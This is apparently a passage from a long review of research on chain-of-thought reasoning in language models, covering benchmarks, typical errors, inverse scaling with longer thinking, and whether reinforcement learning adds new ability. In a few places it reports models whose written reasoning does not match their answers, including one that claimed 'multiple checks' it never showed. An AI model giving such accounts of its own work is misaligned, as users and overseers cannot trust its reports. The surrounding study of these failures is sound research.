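The recent text matters. When Qwen3-14B could read only randomly chosen earlier tokens, instead of the same number of recent ones, it kept 0% of its normal accuracy on GSM8K, 2% on MATH-500 and 27% on GPQA.

Keeping 75% of normal accuracy is a weaker result on GPQA than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would get 25%. The 14B model's normal score was about 60%, and 75% of that is 45%, so the model kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing.

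The window may also not fully cut the model off from older text. The model processed each recent token while it could still read slightly older ones, so some information could pass from token to token through the layers. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) avoids this problem by deleting the old text. Its models reasoned in chunks, and at the end of each chunk the software kept only the question and a short passage of recent text. Reinforcement learning taught them to write down what they would need next. With a total budget of 24,000 tokens, a model trained this way was at least as accurate as one that kept its whole trace.

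*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about worked examples in a prompt. If all T steps of an example apply the same rule, the example shows that rule T times, so the model needs fewer examples. This benefit can disappear if every step uses a different rule.

### Where the three accounts disagree

| | Tong and colleagues | Rameshkumar and colleagues | Nadgir and colleagues |
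|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a task hard | Variety of problems and length of proofs | Lookahead and number of branches | Amount of earlier text needed at each step |
| What they compared | Models trained to write proofs or only verdicts | Existing standard and reasoning models | Models trained to restate the state more or less often |
| Effect of longer chains | Traces can do worse than direct answers | Both classes fail, reasoning models later | Should do little harm if the trace restates the state |

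The first two studies use different measures of breadth, so their results don't conflict. Traces did well on tasks with great variety in one study, while reasoning models failed sooner on graphs with many branches to search in the other. A task can have great variety but need little searching, or the reverse.

The findings on long chains do conflict. A Lean proof shows what remains to be proved after each step, so by Nadgir and colleagues' account it should extend well to longer problems. It didn't on the pigeonhole problems, probably because what remains to be proved is not the complete state. When the model returns to an earlier stage after a dead end, it also needs to identify which options it has already tried, and that information may be thousands of tokens back. The same difficulty arises in the star graph. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a list of the exhausted options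 to each state.

The de Bruijn account also leaves out the difficulty of searching the question. A model following a chain needs to remember only its current position, so c is very small. But it still has to find the next arrow in a long shuffled list, and this was enough to make every model fail. In the window experiment, the question was always fully visible, and questions on those benchmarks are usually short.

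Together, the studies suggest that writing out steps helps most when there is no shortcut to the answer, each step depends on only a little of the earlier text, and the search is small enough to finish.

### Do ordinary benchmarks separate the classes?

The classes can differ even on graphs that require little search. On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark of graph problems, R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, while V3 scored 79% and GPT-4o 75%. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead on these problems is at most about 1.8. The graphs have at least 26 points, but they are so densely connected that most routes are very short. The benchmark could distinguish the two classes in early 2025, but it can't show where reasoning models start to fail.

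On many common benchmarks, thinking now adds little. *HRBench* (2026) reports these scores for a hybrid model:

| Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| GPQA | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 53.3% |

With thinking off, the model still wrote an average of 1,700 tokens per MATH-500 problem, enough for a short worked solution. On AIME 2025, it averaged 12,800 tokens per problem but still scored lower than it did with thinking on.

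Results are similar in professional subjects. *ActuBench* (2026) compared six pairs of models on hard multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. Thinking raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes another benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, which includes 72 subject areas where thinking helps little or not at all. The tasks that do benefit include graph problems, arithmetic, formal logic and strategic games.

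Many benchmarks also no longer separate the best models. *HyperLogic* (2026) found that three leading models were within three points of each other on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. On the paper's own, harder problems, longer traces didn't mean better results. GLM-5.3 wrote a median of 52,700 tokens per problem, more than twice as many as the two most accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Much like the unfinished pigeonhole proofs, 99 of its 585 runs reached the 131,000-token limit without giving a usable answer.

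Easy benchmarks may still be a fair sample of the questions people ask. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in several large real-world graphs, including one built from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. About 99% of the pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, and 100 is roughly where R1 and o3-mini began to fail. However, half of the mathematical proofs in the NaturalProofs collection have at least 16 lines and a quarter have at least 32, the range in which the models failed at choosing the next step. The researchers counted lines because they couldn't measure lookahead in a written proof, but many lines follow from the previous one without any search.

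## What mistakes are typical of each class?

Accuracy scores don't show how a model reached a wrong answer, so researchers have to read what it wrote to find out. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 411,000 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labeled each sentence by its function, using categories that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people thinking aloud. On a sample of 7,067 sentences, its labels matched human readers' labels 86% of the time.

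### Executing, exploring and checking

The table gives the share of each model's tokens that went into carrying out a method, trying out possible approaches, and checking results.

| Model | Executing | Exploring | Verifying | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 |
| Phi-4 | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 1,316 |
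| Phi-4-Reasoning | 37.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 9,957 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B wrote almost three times as much execution as with thinking off, but 15 times as much verification and nearly 60 times as much exploration. Exploration separates the classes better than execution does, since GPT-4o's share of execution is close to that of the reasoning models. In the study, exploration made up at most 2.6% of any standard model's tokens and at least 9.2% for every reasoning model with a readable trace.

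The order of the sentences differs too. Standard models mostly go from analysis to execution and then to the answer. Reasoning models alternate between exploring and assessing their progress, and a check often leads to more exploring. These loops appear in the trace but hardly at all in the final answer. OpenAI hides the traces of o1-mini and o3-mini, and their answers look much like a standard model's.

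In 500 traces from five reasoning models, Li and colleagues found that wrong answers were associated with exploring for a larger share of the trace and with jumping directly from exploring to an answer. Answers were more often right when the model paused to assess its progress or went back to analyzing the problem. These are correlations, and a model may explore more because the problem is too hard for it.

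### Skipped steps and errors carried forward

Standard models typically make the mistakes one would expect from text with so little checking in it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K word problems and asked them to finish. They cut the middle steps from some of the solutions and ended those with "Therefore, the answer is:".

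In one problem, Rachel is 4 years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34. The partial solution subtracts 4 to get 30 and stops. The remaining steps are to halve 30 to get Leah's age, 15, and add 4 to get Rachel's, 19. Ministral 3B, a small standard model, skipped these steps and answered 17, which is half of 34. This is also early commitment, because the model settled on a number before doing the work that could have ruled it out. When the solution to another problem was cut short in the same way, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the missing steps. Cutting steps lowered Ministral 3B's accuracy from 78% to 63% but had no effect on most of the larger models.

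Models also skip steps when nobody prompts them to. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) reports that incomplete reasoning made up 24% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors and 12% of GPT-4o-mini's, and that Gemini also rushed to conclusions in geometry. The percentages seem to be based on only a few errors in each subject, so they illustrate the mistake without showing how common it is.

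Another problem in *Fragile Thoughts* shows an error carried forward. Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from one friend, and gives half of the total to another. The researchers changed the line 42 + 14 = 56 so that it gave 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, with no mistake of its own. (That makes it a simpler failure than self-conditioning.)

Recalculating doesn't always help. In a problem about washing windows, the partial solution gave 9,600 seconds when the answer should have been in minutes. GPT-4o-mini worked out the correct figure of 160 minutes, then converted it to seconds and answered 9,600.

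### Carrying on after the answer

Standard models check even less on easy problems. On 50 questions from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B with thinking off spent no measurable share of its tokens on exploring or verifying. With thinking on, it spent 56% of its tokens on verifying. Researchers call the extra text overthinking when it doesn't improve the answer.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how much a model writes after settling on its answer by closing the reasoning trace after every sentence and making the model answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change. Stopping early saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2%, so most of this text wasted money and time but did no harm.

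That result probably depends on the tasks, which included multiple-choice questions and choosing a tool from a list. The choice of tool almost never changed. On the much harder AIME problems, He and colleagues' shortened traces showed that Qwen3-32B usually hadn't decided that early.

Continuing to reason becomes a mistake when the model gives up a correct answer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes traces in which the model reaches the right answer, rejects it while checking, and then reasons at greater length to a wrong one. When researchers made models keep reasoning, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the output became repetitive.

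### Dropping a good idea too early

The opposite failure is underthinking, in which a model leaves a promising approach before working it out. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) split the traces of early reasoning models into "thoughts", each pursuing one approach, and found that many wrong responses had started with an approach that could have worked. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the figures, wrong responses used more than three times as many tokens as correct ones (225% more) and switched approach more than five times as often (418% more).

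There are two reasons for caution. Other language models judged whether an abandoned thought was correct, and it counted as correct if even one of them was confident that it was. Models may also switch often because a problem is hard, since trying another approach makes sense when the current one isn't working. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching became more common as MATH-500 problems got harder.

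A better test is to stop the model from switching approaches. *SteadyThought*, published in October 2026, does this to create training examples. At a point where the model switched, the software makes it follow the previous approach through to an answer. The paper also reports that Qwen3-8B often finds a workable approach to an AIME problem early and then switches many more times. The paper's training method therefore discourages switching only where the current approach looks promising.

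Overthinking and underthinking can occur in the same trace. A model may abandon a good approach after a few lines and then use thousands of tokens rechecking a bad one. When Claude failed to solve Apple's puzzles, it often appeared to be rechecking a bad approach in this way.

### Loops and missing answers

Some traces fail because the model keeps repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on AIME problems, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and models trained on another model's traces looped far more than that model did. Most models also looped more on harder problems. Evaluating these models at temperature 0 would therefore cause some of their failures.

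A model can also work through most of a problem without giving a final answer. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, compared the standard and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. Thinking raised the score in mathematics and statistics from 43.9% to 49.9%, but it also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In 18 of the 25 such cases that the researchers read, the thinking model had a plausible partial solution but stopped before giving a complete final answer. In engineering and the natural sciences, it more often misunderstood the problem.

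### Answers that don't follow from the trace

The most detailed study of failed traces, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), tested 205 models on counting identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. The median model was usually right up to about 50 items and usually wrong beyond that, while the best model reached 627.

Across 77 hybrid models, turning thinking on changed this limit by a median of zero items while multiplying the number of tokens by a median of 224. Dai and Fan explain that a model can't tie a note such as "30 so far" to a particular place in the row because the items are identical. The same models can track many more steps when each step has its own name. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89 items but can follow a chain of 299 words in which each word points to the next.

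The researchers then examined 697 traces that had led to wrong answers, with a language model helping to classify them:

| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model named a number first, and its checks then agreed with it | 57 |
| It described a method but did no counting | 47 |
| It counted items it had written itself instead of those in the prompt | 247 |
| It made a real attempt but slipped, or used a number it hadn't measured | 151 |
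| It rechecked until the budget ran out | 140 |
| Its answer never reached the reply | 55 |

In 434 of the 697 traces (62%), the visible reasoning could not have produced the model's answer. One model reported "multiple checks" on a row of 37 items but showed no counting and answered 36. Another counted to 1,000, then wrote that it still had to count the actual row.

Correct answers could also fail to follow from the written working. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. The model may therefore have computed the count in its layers and only repeated it in the trace.

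The count of 434 may be too high for the full traces, because some providers return only a summary, and the full trace may include the work missing from it. Counting identical items is also an unusually bad case for written reasoning, so the rate on ordinary problems could be much lower. Standard models can have the same fault, as one of Nadgir and colleagues' small equation solvers did.

Eight of 16 models that ran out of tokens at a limit of 8,192 still ran out when the limit was raised to 32,768, on rows of only 40 to 100 items.

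### When more thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer traces give worse answers. They asked the model for more or less thinking and, in a separate test, had it answer each question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

The simplest task is to count your fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also includes up to five irrelevant sentences with numbers in them, but the answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without thinking, but only 85–90% with long reasoning traces. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when irrelevant Python code replaced the sentences. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved on the Python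 version when asked to think more.

R1's fall in performance is weaker evidence than Opus 4's that extra thinking worsens performance. R1's fall appeared only when the researchers sorted attempts by length, and an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong. Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers asked it to think more.

Judging by the traces, this happened because the models tried to use everything in the prompt. They considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. They also misjudged questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people and the 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began a probability calculation, although the answer is 1. Adding distractors to such questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder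 to recognize.

In another task, the model had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of other students' habits and grades largely fixed this.

On logic puzzles in which clues match people to properties, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer attempts, which contained more second-guessing. When the researchers set the amount of thinking, the results were mixed, and o3 did better with more thinking on the largest puzzles, the only ones without distracting clues. More thinking did no harm on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The decline therefore seems to depend heavily on misleading material in the prompt.

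*Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports this. Without distractors, longer attempts were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With distractors, they were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested. But this study also sorted attempts by length, so it has the same weakness as the R1 result.

### Other text in the prompt can cut the checking short

Irrelevant text can also shorten traces. When *Reasoning Shift* put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

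Most of the shortening comes after the model has found an answer. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened the part of the trace before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. When the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces were deleted and the model wrote them again, it ended the trace in 46% of cases with the Shakespeare in the prompt and in 21% without it. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" half as often.

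The effect of shorter reasoning traces on accuracy varies greatly. The largest reduction in length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question as the second question in a conversation, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the same benchmark, the Shakespeare text shortened gpt-oss-120b's traces by 66% and lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%. The lost text probably included both needless continuation and checking that the model needed.

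The effect is stronger with thinking on. Qwen3.5-27B's traces became 53% shorter on MATH-500, while its answers with thinking off became 19% shorter. Lost checks don't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Extra training on prompts with irrelevant text kept a 7-billion-parameter model's traces at nearly full length, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

### Recovering from an inserted error

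If reasoning models check more, they should recover better when someone puts a mistake into their working. Two studies from 2026 tested recovery. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the mistake was in the partial solution, as with Mark's buttons. These are some of the results, from 100 problems per model:

| Model | Correct partial solution | Partial solution with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
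| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

Small models mostly carried the inserted errors forward, while large models mostly caught them. Gemini 3 Flash called one a typo and corrected it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models and changed each model's own trace. They added a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text at one of five points, then let the model continue eight times. The models nearly always recovered, and the strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row. A wrong step made the rest of the trace 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models.

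Expressions of doubt seem to contribute to recovery from disruptions. They normally made up about 15% of sentences, became much more common just after a disruption, and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model rewrote the trace in a more confident style without changing its content, doubt fell to about 7% of sentences and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after a disruption helped by an average of 20 percentage points when the model had been led onto an unrelated topic early in the trace, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

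These studies can't establish that reasoning models recover from errors and standard models don't. von Recum and colleagues ran no standard models in their recovery test, and used only problems that all nine reasoning models had already solved. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't separate the effect of training from that of size, or report whether thinking was on in the hybrid models. Size clearly matters within the reasoning class. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it took over a damaged trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered 67% of the time when it took over one from QwQ-32B.

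The closest thing to a comparison between classes is a preliminary test in which models had to find the first mistake in someone else's working. Two versions of Qwen3-30B took part:

| Type of working | Thinking version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 50.8% | 2.8% |
| Matching brackets | 38.1% | 15.2% |
| Logical deduction | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8% | 82.9% |
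| Arithmetic | 76.4% | 76.0% |

The thinking version was much better at three of the tasks and about equal on the other two. The standard version's 2.8% is far below GPT-4's 35%, so it may have had trouble specific to that task. Finding a mistake on request is also easier than noticing one unprompted. Recovery has limits in reasoning models too, as Cheng and colleagues found when they gave Qwen3-32B wrong drafts.

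### Failures by class

Most of these failures occur in both classes, though often at different rates. The last column lists the most likely causes, but few of the studies tested them directly.

| Failure | Class | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | **Both**, mainly small standard models | Ministral 3B's answer of 17; 47 counting traces with no counting | The model states a result without doing the work |
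| Early commitment | **Both** | Gemini 2.0 Flash's rushed conclusions; 57 counting traces that began with a number | Later text tends to agree with an answer already given |
| Errors carried forward | **Both**, mainly small models | GPT-4o-mini and Mark's buttons; Qwen3-32B given a wrong solution | Little checking; trust in text already in the prompt |
| Needless continuation | Reasoning | Datta and colleagues: 760 tokens after the last change of answer | The model doesn't recognize when it can stop |
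| Dropping good ideas early | Reasoning | *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*; *SteadyThought* | Switching before testing an approach; partly problem difficulty |
| Loops | Mainly reasoning | All models tested on AIME at low temperature | Low randomness, small size, training on another model's traces |
| Exhausted budget or missing answer | **Both**, mainly reasoning | 195 of 697 counting traces; V3 and GPT-4o on long graph problems | Repeated checking, or a limit too small for the task |
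| Answer doesn't follow from the working | **Both** | Dai and Fan: 434 of 697 wrong traces | The layers produce an answer separately from the text |
| Longer thinking lowers accuracy | Reasoning | Gema and colleagues: Claude Opus 4 from nearly 100% to 85–90% | More chances to use irrelevant material |
| Other text shortens the working | **Both**, more with thinking on | *Reasoning Shift*: 53% shorter with thinking on, 19% with it off | Checking habits that don't carry over to unfamiliar prompts |

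## What do different accuracy curves show about built-in reasoning ability?

As tasks get longer, a reasoning model's accuracy curve usually stays high for longer than a standard model's. Sometimes this is because the reasoning model has more reasoning ability built into its weights, but a model can also get a better curve by using the same ability more reliably or by writing more text before answering.

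### Three explanations for a gap

Training may have given one model a new ability, so that it solves problems it couldn't have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. Or training may have improved its use of an ability it already had, so that it might now find a solution nearly every time where it used to find one once in fifty attempts. The model may instead be using more computation per answer, in which case the other model would do as well if it wrote as many tokens.

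All three can be true of one pair of models. DeepSeek-R1 had more training than V3 and also writes far more text. In a hybrid model, the weights are the same with thinking on and off, so new ability can't explain a gap between the two settings.

### Worse steps, better curve

Suppose model A makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never corrects one. Model B makes a mistake on 2% of steps but catches and fixes three quarters of them, which leaves an error rate of 0.5%. The compounding formula gives these chances of finishing without an error:

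| Steps | A | B | B, limited to 16,384 tokens | B, if it stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| 81 | 44% | 67% | 67% | 19% |
| 82 | 44% | 66% | 0% | 19% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

At 100 steps, B succeeds much more often than A, although it is less accurate on each step before checking. Its advantage comes entirely from the checks. If they also turned one correct step in 200 into an error, B's error rate would rise to about 1% and its curve would nearly match A's.

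The fourth column assumes that B writes 200 tokens per step, including its checks, and applies the token limit that Artificial Analysis sets for non-reasoning models. B can finish 81 steps within the limit, using 16,200 tokens, but 82 steps would take 16,400 and exceed it. B's accuracy therefore drops from 67% to zero when the task gets one step longer, even though its ability hasn't changed. If A writes only 20 tokens per step, it stays far below the limit. An evaluator who saw only the two curves might report that B's reasoning collapses at 82 steps and that A is the better model for long tasks.

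### Does the base model catch up with more attempts?

One way to test whether reinforcement learning adds new ability is to give the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem in any attempt, the ability to solve it didn't have to come from reinforcement learning.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, sampling settings and limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the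 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Say a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts, while the trained model solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the trained model scores 54%. With 18 attempts, both score about 60%. With 128, the base model solves nearly all ten problems, while the trained model still solves six.

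Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning helps models find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't extend their reasoning beyond the base model's.

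A model may guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, which had only about six such problems per model, the base model had written valid solutions to five and the trained model to four. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

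Counting successes in 256 attempts measures what a model can reach within that limit, which can overstate or understate what it is able to do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A model that can solve a problem, but only once in 1,000 attempts on average, would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

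By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by R1, a stronger model, remained much more accurate than its base model however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that such training, called distillation, teaches new ways of reasoning. The distilled model probably also wrote longer responses, so some of its lead may have come from extra computation.

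### Would longer training make a difference?

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if training runs for long enough and the model keeps exploring. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Their training penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, which they periodically reset.

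Four of the *ProRL* researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a more skeptical study that gave the starting model and the trained ones up to thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

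The losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one, but the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841. Training lost 6.8% of the questions the model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. Some changes in both directions will be due to chance, since a model may solve a very hard question in one set of attempts and miss it in the next.

Results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, the trained model got 96% right with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. *ProRL*'s claim holds for some tasks but not all. The comparison also starts from a model that already wrote long traces, so it doesn't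 measure what the first round of reasoning training adds to a standard model.

### Can steering turn a base model into a reasoning model?

If reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses its existing abilities, those abilities should be possible to bring out without retraining. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

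The researchers first used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds, which correspond to operations such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each kind, they then found a direction in the base model's activations that made it write that kind of sentence. In the test, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the software used the reasoning model's activations to determine which kind of sentence should come next and pushed the base model's activations in the matching direction.

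The method closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy for models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but only 11% for distilled models. With 32 billion parameters, the scores on MATH500 were:

| How the reasoning model was trained | Base model | Base model, steered | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distillation from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

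For the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the software steered only about 5–12% of tokens. Steering with random directions instead made the base models perform worse than they did without steering. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. They add that the low figure for distilled models could instead reflect a weakness in how they found the directions.

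The title slightly overstates the experiment's result. The steered base model can carry out the operations, but it needs a trained model to choose them. Choosing when to check or start over is a large part of solving a hard problem, and one could reasonably call it an ability. Steering also left about half of the MATH500 gap open for the 7-billion-parameter pair, compared with 5% for the smallest pair.

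Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) got similar results from a simpler experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own answers but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%.

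Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5%, so copying the trained model's vocabulary isn't enough. Favoring responses to which the base model already assigned high probability had improved results on easier problems, but it brought no consistent gain on AIME.

More computation may also explain part of the gain. The few borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217 for the combination, close to the trained model's 6,504. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models both solved about 61%, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices thus seem useful beyond what its own score with 256 attempts shows, but each attempt by the combination requires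 running both models.

### Some of the early gain is formatting

A trained model can also score higher because it formats its answers the way the grading program requires. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a small Qwen2.5 model a strict score, which required the right answer inside the correct tags, and a lenient score, which required only the right answer.

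Brief reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers with the tags from 9% to 53%. The lenient score changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the answers themselves. A related model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

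These were small models with modest scores. A developer's best model presumably handles tags correctly, but formatting can still distort comparisons that start from a base model.

### Can a model learn to combine skills it already has?

The best evidence for new ability comes from artificial tasks, because researchers know what the model learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model several functions that change a string of characters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a second task whose basic functions the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

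In *Select and Improve* (2026), similar training didn't teach a model that could solve single algebra problems to solve chains of three to five of them. Reinforcement learning improved the model substantially only when its earlier training had included some chains of two. *Composition-RL* (2026) also found that practice on short chains helps with longer ones. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% of three-part problems after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69% after reinforcement learning on two-part problems.

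How a problem's parts fit together also matters. In the Countdown game, players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models still had trouble when most of the calculation was in the right-hand part of the expression.

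In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could check every step their model wrote. The model had to shrink a string to a single letter using rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". After reinforcement learning, it began to combine rules, turning "bae" directly into "a". Within 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none of the hardest 32, whereas the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

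The base model lacked room as well as skill, because the ordinary solutions to these problems were too long for the 256-token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of them the long way, so the improvement may not be entirely a new ability. The model did learn the shortcuts, though, since it had practiced only single rules before. Results were similar with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

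### When better steps look like a new ability

According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving the separate steps of a task. The compounding formula shows why this could work. A model with 90% step accuracy completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will almost always fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises its step accuracy to 99%, it succeeds on the first attempt 37% of the time.

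By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model has gained a new ability, because the base model couldn't solve the task in a realistic number of attempts. But someone who looked at single steps would see only that the model had become more reliable at something it usually got right. So on long tasks, whether a model has gained a new ability or uses an existing one better depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. Many of the tests in which base models caught up used ordinary mathematics problems, where a base model is more likely to occasionally get every step right.

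### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

A model learns nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning on a problem it fails every time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the limit of what a model could solve and trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of them. They then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three benchmarks, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

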